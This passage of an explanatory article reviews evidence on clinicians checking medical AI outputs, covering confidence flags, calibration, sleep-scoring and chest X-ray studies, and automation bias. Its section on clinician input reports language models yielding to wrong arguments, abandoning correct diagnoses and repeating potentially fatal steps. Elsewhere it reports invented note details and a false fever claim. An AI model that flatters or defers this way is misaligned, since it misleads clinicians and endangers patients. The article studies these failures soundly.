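| 500 | 150 | 120 | 14 | 350 | 394 |
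| 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 30 | 250 | 330 |
| 2,000 | 350 | 280 | 66 | 150 | 286 |
| 4,000 | 440 | 352 | 142 | 60 | 290 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 380 | 0 | 480 |

Flagging 4,000 cases instead of 2,000 doubles the reviewers' work and leaves slightly more errors. Only 4.5% of the extra 2,000 answers are wrong, and these reviewers introduce more errors than they fix when the error rate is below about 4.8%. Reviewing every case leaves only slightly fewer errors than having no review at all. The best threshold depends on the reviewers' accuracy as well as the AI's scores, so a hospital can't find it from the scores alone.

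### Ways to choose the cases

A confidence threshold is the simplest method, but it can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax divides 100% among the labels the network was trained on, even if none of them fits. If the ECG from the man with two hearts produced raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, the network would assign 99% confidence to the top label.

Another method is to run two or more models and flag the cases on which they disagree. This can catch errors that one model makes with high confidence, as long as the others don't share its weakness. But disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so a poor second model will produce many unnecessary flags.

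A system can also check directly whether an input is unfamiliar. For example, it might convert each heart strip into a list of numbers, measure the distance to the most similar training strips, and flag any strip that is further away than 99% of the training strips were from their own neighbours. Because the distance measures only how unusual a strip is, this check may flag strips that are easy for the network and miss ambiguous ones that look familiar.

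Finally, developers can train a second model to predict when the main one will be wrong. *COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with simpler methods on sleep recordings from 20 people. The task was to label each 30-second epoch as wake, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest). For each person, every method accepted the same number of epochs, for a total of 20,639 out of 42,308, and set the rest aside.

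| How the method chose epochs to accept | Errors among accepted epochs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two models | 2,284 | 11.1% |
| Main model's confidence | 1,467 | 7.1% |
| Error score learnt from the main model's outputs | 1,198 | 5.8% |
| Error score learnt from both models' outputs | 867 | 4.2% |

Disagreement alone was a worse signal than confidence, but it was valuable when combined with both models' confidence. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Song and colleagues chose this version of the learned score as their basis for comparison after the planned analysis. They also did not have anyone review the rejected epochs.

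A learned error score predicts only whether the AI will be wrong, while *learned deferral* also accounts for whether the clinician is likely to be right. An early example is CoDoC, a system for medical imaging that Google researchers published in 2023. It learnt from past cases for which it had the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis. Suppose that, for scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI had been right in 70% of past cases and clinicians in 85%. The system would then pass such cases to clinicians. If clinicians had been right in only 65%, it would keep the AI's answer, even if that answer was very uncertain. However, this approach needs a record of clinicians' decisions on the same kind of case, and that record may not apply to a new hospital or a less experienced team.

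### Calibrated scores and confident errors

Developers often report how trustworthy a model's confidence is as its *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the cases into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of cases in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), then answers 40 with 70% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

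A model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero can still make confident errors. If it gives 8,000 answers with 97% confidence, 240 of them will be wrong, and a rule that sends answers below 80% confidence to review will catch none of those errors. A model that got all 8,000 right at that confidence would be underconfident, and so not perfectly calibrated.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing cases. If it is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its scores give no reason to review one case before another. Choosing cases requires wrong answers to score lower than right ones, which is a separate property called *discrimination*. Song and colleagues point out that recalibration doesn't change which cases a threshold can separate if it keeps the scores in the same order. A hospital that reviews the least certain 10%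 would review exactly the same cases before and after. (With a fixed threshold of 0.80, the number of flagged cases could change.)

### Twenty nights of sleep

These flags suit sleep clinics, where a technician normally labels all 960 epochs in an eight-hour recording. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (Kang, DeYoung and colleagues, 2021) tested them with real review. The software is now old and labeled only 67% of epochs correctly, but the study shows what can happen when a person reviews the flagged cases.

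The software used one channel of brain activity to estimate the probability of each of the five stages. It then calculated the *entropy* of those probabilities, which measures how spread out they are:

*S* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is zero if one stage has all the probability and 2.32 bits if all five are equally likely. The researchers flagged every epoch above 1 bit, the value when two stages have 50% each. This threshold can miss an epoch that is nearly tied between two stages and flag one where a single stage is clearly the most likely. An epoch at 55% wake and 45% N1 has an entropy of 0.99 bits and is not flagged, while an epoch at 70% wake with 10% on each of three other stages has 1.36 bits and is flagged.

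The software flagged between 18% and 81% of each night's epochs, and about 40% on average. It flagged about 25% of epochs in the ten people without sleep apnoea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep) and about 55% in the ten with it. A technician then labelled the flagged epochs using every channel of the recording, including breathing and blood oxygen, without seeing the software's answer. This took 15 to 40 minutes per recorded night.

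The researchers used kappa to measure agreement with a full manual scoring of the same night, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each night.

| What happened to the flagged epochs | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Software's label kept | 0.55 |
| Technician reviewed all of them | 0.54 |
| Technician reviewed only clinically important ones | 0.64 |
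| Replaced with the reference answer | 0.83 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 0.28, which is the gain from replacing the flagged epochs with the reference answer. A real technician who reviewed all of them produced no average gain. Agreement rose on 11 nights, stayed the same on two and fell on seven. In one patient with severe apnoea, it fell from 0.55 to 0.15.

That patient's result would have been 0.95 if the flagged epochs had been given the reference answers, so nearly all the disagreements were in those epochs. This is less impressive given that the flags covered 81% of the night, and review still made agreement worse. The reference was also scored by a human, so the figure of 0.15 reflects disagreement between two people and doesn't show which of them was right.

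Restricting review to clinically important distinctions, such as REM versus N3, helped significantly. The researchers ignored doubts about wake versus N1, which experts also find hard to tell apart. The rule seems sensible, but they introduced it only after full review had failed to help, so it needs a new test. The reported 60% saving in scoring time also calls for caution, because it matches the share of epochs that nobody reviewed and the paper gives no time for scoring the same nights in full.

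The flags also missed many errors. Misclassified epochs averaged 1.07 bits of entropy, only just above the threshold, while correctly classified ones averaged 0.63. For N1 the order was reversed, with 1.11 bits for misclassified epochs and 1.32 for correct ones. The accuracy of high-confidence classifications was 90% for N2 but only 65% for N3.

### Later sleep-scoring studies

Newer models are more accurate, and studies generally find that their confidence is informative. *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice* (2023) found that the U-Sleep model was less confident about epochs where it disagreed with human scoring. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), which tested U-Sleep on people with Parkinson's disease or a disorder of REM sleep, found a strong linear relationship between confidence and accuracy. It suggests using a confidence threshold to find epochs that contain brief awakenings.

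*Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* (Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of the workload. The model agreed with the majority of five technicians on 82% of epochs from 56 people with sleep apnoea. The least certain 40% of epochs contained over 80% of the disagreements. A reviewer who checked only those would see 400 of every 1,000 epochs, including about 144 of the 180 disagreements, and miss the other 36. They would spend nearly two-thirds of their time on epochs that the model already had right.

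Entropy performed slightly worse in this study than simpler measures such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely stages. This may be because, as in the coin-toss example, entropy can be lower when two stages are about equally likely than when one stage is clearly the most likely and several others have small probabilities.

Rusanen and colleagues also compared using a fixed threshold to flag epochs with flagging a fixed percentage of them. With a threshold, difficult nights can get more flags than easy ones, but the number of flags also depends on calibration and can rise sharply with a new type of sensor. A fixed percentage makes the workload predictable but wastes time on easy nights and misses uncertain epochs on hard ones. They suggest letting the technician adjust the setting for each recording. Like Song and colleagues, they did not have anyone correct the flagged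 epochs, so neither study shows whether review would work better than it did in 2021.

### When experts disagree as well

Experts disagree about the sleep stage of many epochs. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* examined recordings that 6, 9 or 12 people had scored. All scorers agreed on only 46% of epochs when there were 6 of them, 38% when there were 9 and 32% when there were 12. The AI's probabilities closely matched the split among the scorers, so if it gave an epoch 60% N1 and 40% wake, about six in ten experts would probably choose N1.

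The low confidence for such an epoch accurately reflects the recording. If one more technician reviews it, there is a 40% chance that they will choose wake, making the final label the minority view. This probably explains much of the disappointing result in Kang and colleagues' study. A single extra opinion can't settle a question on which experts are divided, so the technician was not necessarily careless.

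Using more experts can help somewhat. *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) notes that consensus outperforms individual judgement, and that experts disagree especially often where one sleep stage changes into another. But a consensus is still an opinion, although a more stable one. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026) warns that a model that perfectly matches one reference scoring may only be reproducing one person's view. Some of the "errors" in all these studies are therefore differences of opinion, which no flag or reviewer could reliably remove.

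The usual remedy for ambiguous data is to collect more. For instance, a second lead or a pulse waveform could settle whether the heart really paused. More data may not be enough to settle a sleep stage. In two recordings described in *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep*, software that used only heart and breathing signals gave each stage a probability similar to the share of 12 human scorers who chose it. If different signals show the same ambiguity, the ambiguity may be in the sleep itself, since people do not fall asleep exactly at the boundary between two 30-second epochs.

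Sometimes it is best to leave an uncertain epoch unresolved. A doctor checking for sleep apnoea may only need to know whether the patient was asleep, not whether an epoch is stage N2 or N3, so the report could give both probabilities. But for suspected narcolepsy, the start of sleep and the timing of REM matter, so uncertain epochs that affect them may deserve several opinions or another night's recording.

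### When the recording is new to the model

A clinician is more likely to help when the model's uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data. Rusanen and colleagues trained their model on standard sleep-laboratory recordings, then applied it to 50 home recordings made with forehead electrodes. Ten technicians scored each recording. With the same uncertainty cut-off, a median of 10.3% of epochs counted as uncertain based on the model's probabilities, compared with 2.4% based on disagreement among the technicians. The unfamiliar electrodes may account for some of the difference. If so, many of the extra flags were for epochs that technicians could read without much trouble.

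However, the 2.4% figure greatly understates how often the technicians disagreed. The uncertainty measure was one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, with a cut-off of 0.6. A five-to-five split between two stages gives only 0.5, so an epoch counted as uncertain only if the ten technicians' votes were spread over at least three stages. The model flagged only 54% of these uncertain epochs when no technician had marked the epoch as doubtful, and 61% when at least one had.

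Rusanen and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not separate poor data from disagreement among the people who labelled its training data. A clinic could learn more by checking separately for unfamiliar inputs. If half the recordings from a new device are flagged as unfamiliar, the clinic should probably have the model retrained or stop using it with that device, because checking thousands of epochs by hand would only hide the problem. The eye-scan system needed retraining after a change of scanner.

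### Confidence that a model puts into words

Models that answer questions about medical images often state their confidence, for example as 9 out of 10. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and the number can be far too high. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on multiple-choice questions. On the hardest set, MedGemma was right 24% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.656, which implies an average stated confidence of about 89%. Qwen2-VL was right 20% of the time with an ECE of 0.790, which implies that it stated near-certainty on almost every question.

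The researchers trained the models to give better confidence scores. For each training question, they also replaced the scan with a black image and altered the wrong answer options, then measured how often the model was still right. Given only a black image, the models still described findings such as a swollen hand. The training taught them to lower their confidence when losing the image made them less accurate.

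MedGemma's results on the easiest set show why a low ECE can mislead a hospital. SteerConf, an existing method, combines the model's answers to several differently worded prompts. AUC here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| Method | ECE | AUC | Share of questions flagged | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.146 | 0.628 | 0.1% | Almost none |
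| SteerConf | 0.050 | 0.693 | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| New training | 0.184 | 0.926 | 10.6% | 49.8% |

All three used the same threshold, 3 on the stated scale. SteerConf had by far the best calibration but caught only a tenth of the errors, because most of its scores were close to the model's average accuracy whether the answer was right or wrong. The newly trained model had the worst ECE but was much better at giving wrong answers low scores, and more than nine in ten of the answers it flagged were wrong. Half of its errors would still have gone through without review.

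The advantage shrank on unfamiliar questions. The trained MedGemma's AUC fell to 0.640 on a set of medium difficulty and 0.514 on the hardest, where every method was close to chance. At a stricter threshold, training still reduced wrong recommendations on the hardest set from 76 to 25 per 100 questions. But because its AUC was near 0.5, the model did this by making fewer recommendations, not by identifying which were right. This is safer than unfounded confidence, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which cases to check first. Larger models, or models answering questions without fixed options, may do better, but this study didn't test either.

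### What the flag should say

"Low confidence" tells the cardiologist to look at the strip but not what to look for. A more useful flag would name the competing answers, such as "pause or loose electrode". In the sleep study, Kang and colleagues suggest showing the two most likely stages so that the technician can decide whether the difference matters for that patient. They also caution that the effect of knowing the software's answer beforehand needs more research. (How reviewers respond to such suggestions is a separate question.)

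LaRocco and colleagues propose presenting ambiguous and unfamiliar cases differently. Doing so would also require a flag that shows which kind each case is. The flag would sometimes be wrong, because methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty only produce estimates.

*Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for dementia care, proposes showing clinicians the reference case behind the system's judgement, called a "cornerstone case", so they can compare it with the uncertain case and look for the difference that matters. Suppose a 72-year-old woman has memory loss, kidney disease and a high level of p-tau217, a blood protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The reference patient also has memory loss and high p-tau217, with a confirmed diagnosis of Alzheimer's, but doesn't have kidney disease, which can raise the protein level. A doctor comparing the two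 records has a specific reason to doubt the AI's conclusion and might order a brain scan to check for Alzheimer's.

The proposal suits systems built from written rules, where experts can add a rule in response to a particular patient and keep that patient's record with it. A neural network usually doesn't base its answer on a single case. The software could find a similar past patient afterwards, but that patient might have had little to do with the model's conclusion. The comparison could still help the doctor with a conclusion check, but it would not be a reliable process check.

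Kang, Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reference cases help doctors find errors. They also warn that doctors need to take care when explaining the uncertainty to patients and families, and that too many flags could cause alarm fatigue or make doctors doubt sound conclusions. If such doubt led reviewers in the 10,000-case example to overturn 20% of the correct answers they saw instead of 4%, they would introduce 150 errors instead of 30, and the total left after review would rise from 330 to 450.

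## Whether clinicians who see the data catch more AI errors

In the 10,000-case example, reviewers corrected an assumed 80% of the wrong answers they saw. Clinicians in experiments have often done much worse, even with the patient's images or history in front of them. Researchers usually test this by making the AI's advice wrong for some cases and comparing the clinicians' answers with those they give after correct advice or none.

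### Wrong advice beside a chest X-ray

Two experiments from 2022 used AI systems that are now old, but their designs are still useful. In the first, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians could see each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays.

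Participating clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Most of this drop came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

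The explanations should have given the biased model away, because they showed it concentrating entirely on parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. Jabbour expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions, but the explanations made almost no difference. A process check can hardly get easier than that. (The participants were not radiologists, and they were answering an online survey rather than treating patients.)

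In the second experiment, published in 2024, 132 radiologists and 88 other US physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. They read a short patient history and opened the X-ray in a full viewer before seeing any advice, and they could go back to the X-ray afterwards. The advice was wrong for two of the eight X-rays, chosen at random. Some physicians saw a box around the finding that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease.

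| Explanation | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Wrong advice was assigned to X-rays at random, so harder X-rays can't explain the gap. But the physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so nobody knows how many X-rays they would have read correctly without it. The boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

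In both experiments, participants followed wrong advice even though they had the raw X-ray. They might have done even worse without it, but neither experiment included a group without the X-ray for comparison.

Better explanations may not add much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map could easily be chance. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

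### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

Newer experiments have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

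Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The altered recommendations also lowered the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages probably understate the harm in the affected cases. If the scores cover all six cases and the physicians did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

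Here the raw data were a page of text that every participant could read in full, without having to search two weeks of heart recordings or interpret a faint shadow on an image. The physicians had also learnt to be critical of AI, but many still accepted its errors.

A follow-up trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help physicians decide when to doubt AI recommendations. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

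Physicians who saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw neither (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because both groups had the same cases and recommendations, so the difference came from telling physicians where to look harder. But the trial tested the two signals together, so it's unclear which one helped. The higher score could also reflect rejecting more bad advice, accepting good advice more readily, or both.

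The form of the AI's advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images, either without AI or with one of several kinds of language-model output. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, the steps may help because they reveal the AI's assumptions.

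A model's written reasoning often isn't what determined its answer, so it can be useless for the process check, but it can still help with the conclusion check. A radiologist can compare a statement such as "there is fluid at the base of the left lung" with the image even if the model never used that statement. The result for lists, however, suggests that a flag naming competing answers, such as "pause or loose electrode", could also mislead people if neither answer is right.

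In the 2026 skin-disease study in *Nature Medicine*, people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that every kind of explanation improved their accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI, and that explanations from a language model were especially persuasive. This deference is a risk because the improvement it brings would disappear if the AI became less accurate.

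### A review screen for AI interviews

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the "clinician cockpit", a screen that Google researchers built for checking an AI's work. They used it with g-AMIE, a language-model system that interviews patients by text. g-AMIE is not supposed to offer a diagnosis or treatment advice during the interview. Afterwards, it writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient, and a primary care physician decides what to send.

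Ten physicians helped design the screen, which shows the full interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note has separate sections for what the patient said, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The physician can check statements in the note against the transcript, which is the raw data here, without having attended the interview.

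In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario had three interviews: one by g-AMIE, one by an early-career primary care physician, and one by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers followed the same rule as g-AMIE against giving advice and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had conducted each interview. Independent physicians rated the outcome.

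The reviewers approved the message, with or without edits, for 56 of g-AMIE's 60 cases (93.3%). They approved the same share of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, and 80% of the early-career physicians' cases. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' work, probably because its notes were wordier. It took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician, although the consultation times come from an earlier study.

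Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the list of possible diagnoses. They also removed invented details and added instructions to escalate care about as often as they did for the human interviewers. On average, they thought 40% of sections needed edits likely to matter clinically.

The independent raters viewed the edits less favorably, judging that they improved the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. Edits improved the diagnoses in more cases when the original drafts were weaker, with improvements in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and ten of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. As in the formula for when review lowers accuracy, a better draft leaves the reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses that an edit could make worse.

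Some wrong diagnoses almost certainly reached the approved messages. Another AI scored g-AMIE's leading diagnosis as correct in 81.7% of cases, which leaves 11 wrong. Even if the four improved cases and the four unapproved messages were all among those 11, three would have gone through. (The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the longer list in 91.7% of cases, so a patient with the wrong leading diagnosis might still have had the right test.)

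The transcript also can't show answers to questions that g-AMIE never asked. Its interviews covered only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, though this was better than either human group. A reviewer who checked every line of the note against the transcript would find nothing about the symptoms it didn't cover, and would have to notice the gap and ask for a follow-up.

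Vedadi and colleagues showed that review on this kind of screen is practical and fairly quick. They did not test whether the transcript helps, because every reviewer had it, and they did not plant errors in the notes to see how many the reviewers would catch.

### Answering before the AI does

Having the cardiologist read the heart strip before the word "pause" appears may not be enough to prevent errors. Physicians in the second chest X-ray experiment also looked at the image first, and most still gave wrong answers when the advice was wrong. However, they had not committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and someone who has written one down may be less willing to abandon it.

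In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before making their own diagnosis with physicians who saw it after. Seventy US physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some read its analysis first. Others answered first using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise their answers after reading its response.

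| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Answering first had no visible benefit, but the researchers planted no errors. The AI usually scored higher than the physicians, so deferring to it generally helped. A trial with wrong advice might favour answering first.

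Among physicians who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, although the paper gives 146 cases for this group.) An ordinary review of accuracy would show a clear success, and the 12 cases that got worse could be overlooked.

One physician checked the AI's claim that a patient had a fever against the case description and pointed out that it didn't mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C), and the AI's reply acknowledged the error. Like the made-up digestive disease in AICare's summary, this error was easy to catch because it could be checked against a single entry in the record.

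A disadvantage of having physicians answer first is that the AI may borrow from their answers if it sees them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them and in 3% when it had not. The AI seems to have borrowed from the physician's diagnoses even though it was instructed to make an independent analysis.

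### When the clinician misleads the model

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this influence on a larger scale. They tested 21 versions of eight language models, some of which differed only in how much they reasoned before answering, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The conversations were simulated, and no clinicians took part. Each model analysed a case first alone and then alongside either an expert's reasoning or misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended unsuitable next steps.

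The expert's reasoning raised the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading reasoning lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, but the models differed greatly. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its own reasoning turned off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

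The models also repeated dangerous suggestions, including steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. In 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps at least once, and the high-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. A doctor who had proposed such a step might take the repetition as confirmation.

In another test, the simulated clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis only about 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

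Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. The first was adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the loss in correct diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert input. The second was running the model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the answers. With this filter, models repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal steps, down from 32.1%, but kept only about 73% of the helpful ones. Newer models may be less susceptible to this problem, but a hospital would need to test the one it uses to find out.

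For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's opinion before sharing the clinician's. This keeps the clinician's opinion from influencing the AI, but the AI's opinion may then influence the clinician. Clinicians can avoid both problems by writing down a diagnosis, giving the model only the patient's data, and then comparing the two answers. This takes longer, and neither study tested it with planted errors.

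### Experience with the images

Experienced readers usually resist wrong advice better. The clearest evidence comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

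In 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reported a smaller experiment with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where a small artery branches off.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly after right advice | Mammograms rated correctly after wrong advice | Brain scans called normal without AI | Same scans called normal after a false alarm |
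|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The inexperienced readers did nearly as well as the experts when the AI's mammogram advice was right or when they read the brain scans without AI, but they fell further behind when the AI was wrong. A hospital that tests junior staff only on reading images without AI could therefore overestimate how well they can supervise it.

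The very experienced readers' perfect stability on the brain scans is less certain than it looks, because it is based on 30 readings. On the mammograms, even the experts were wrong more than half the time after wrong advice, moving towards the suggestion although they had the image and knew how to read it.

Studies in other specialties broadly agree. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. But *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiographers and students. However, it grouped experienced radiographers with newly qualified ones, who may perform much like final-year students. Participants also used their own devices and could not return to an earlier image until the end of each examination. These viewing conditions may have reduced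 the benefit of experience.

### Twelve minutes a case

None of these experiments compared how clinicians did on the same cases with more and less time. Lack of time is still a common and plausible explanation for missed errors, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists time pressure among the things that make clinicians more likely to accept bad advice.

The trial in Pakistan shows that ample time isn't enough. Its physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than the one minute that the cardiologist with 120 AI conclusions a day might have for each, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A physician who trusts the recommendation may spend all 12 minutes looking for evidence that supports it.

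Errors were also much more common in these experiments than they should be in a good clinical product. The advice was wrong for a quarter of the chest X-rays in the second experiment, 30% of the later mammograms and half the written cases. Participants who noticed a few errors may have become more careful, so clinicians who rarely see an error could do worse. But participants also knew that no real patient would suffer, which may have made them less careful than at work. An experiment could test the effect of error frequency by giving one group an error in every four cases and another an error in every hundred, but none of these did.

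Poor detection is also hard to notice when AI errors are rare. In Jabbour's experiment, standard predictions without explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. If 5% of a hospital's patients received biased predictions and the rest received standard ones, average accuracy would still rise by about 2.2 points (0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3), even though clinicians would do worse for that 5%. Average accuracy would stay higher than without AI until about 20% of patients received biased predictions.

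### Cases in which the AI is unsure

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary cases, not cases that a system selected because its own confidence was low. In the second chest X-ray experiment, physicians did see a confidence figure between 65% and 94%, but the researchers assigned it at random, so a low figure didn't mean that the X-ray was hard or that the advice was likely to be wrong. Physicians still responded to the figure, and radiologists responded differently from the others. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only if the stated confidence was low, while other physicians did so only if it was high.

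The traffic-light trial is closer to a test of low-certainty review, because its signal estimated whether each recommendation was right. However, the signal came from other models rather than from ChatGPT's own confidence. Such a signal may also work better than a general warning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, mentions research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

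The same review describes a pathology assistant that improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. If that is typical, it is a problem for selective review, since many low-certainty cases will be hard for people too. But a case that is hard for a pathologist may be easy for the AI, and vice versa, so the finding doesn't show whether readers also follow wrong suggestions when the AI is unsure.

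None of these experiments isolated the effect of the raw-data view, because all participants had the X-ray, written case or transcript, whatever advice they received. AICare's user study had the same limitation. A study that withheld the image from half the readers would make little sense in radiology, where reading the image is the job. It would be easier to withhold the ECG strip in a study of heart monitors, as long as some of the reported pauses were really caused by loose electrodes, so that there were errors to catch.
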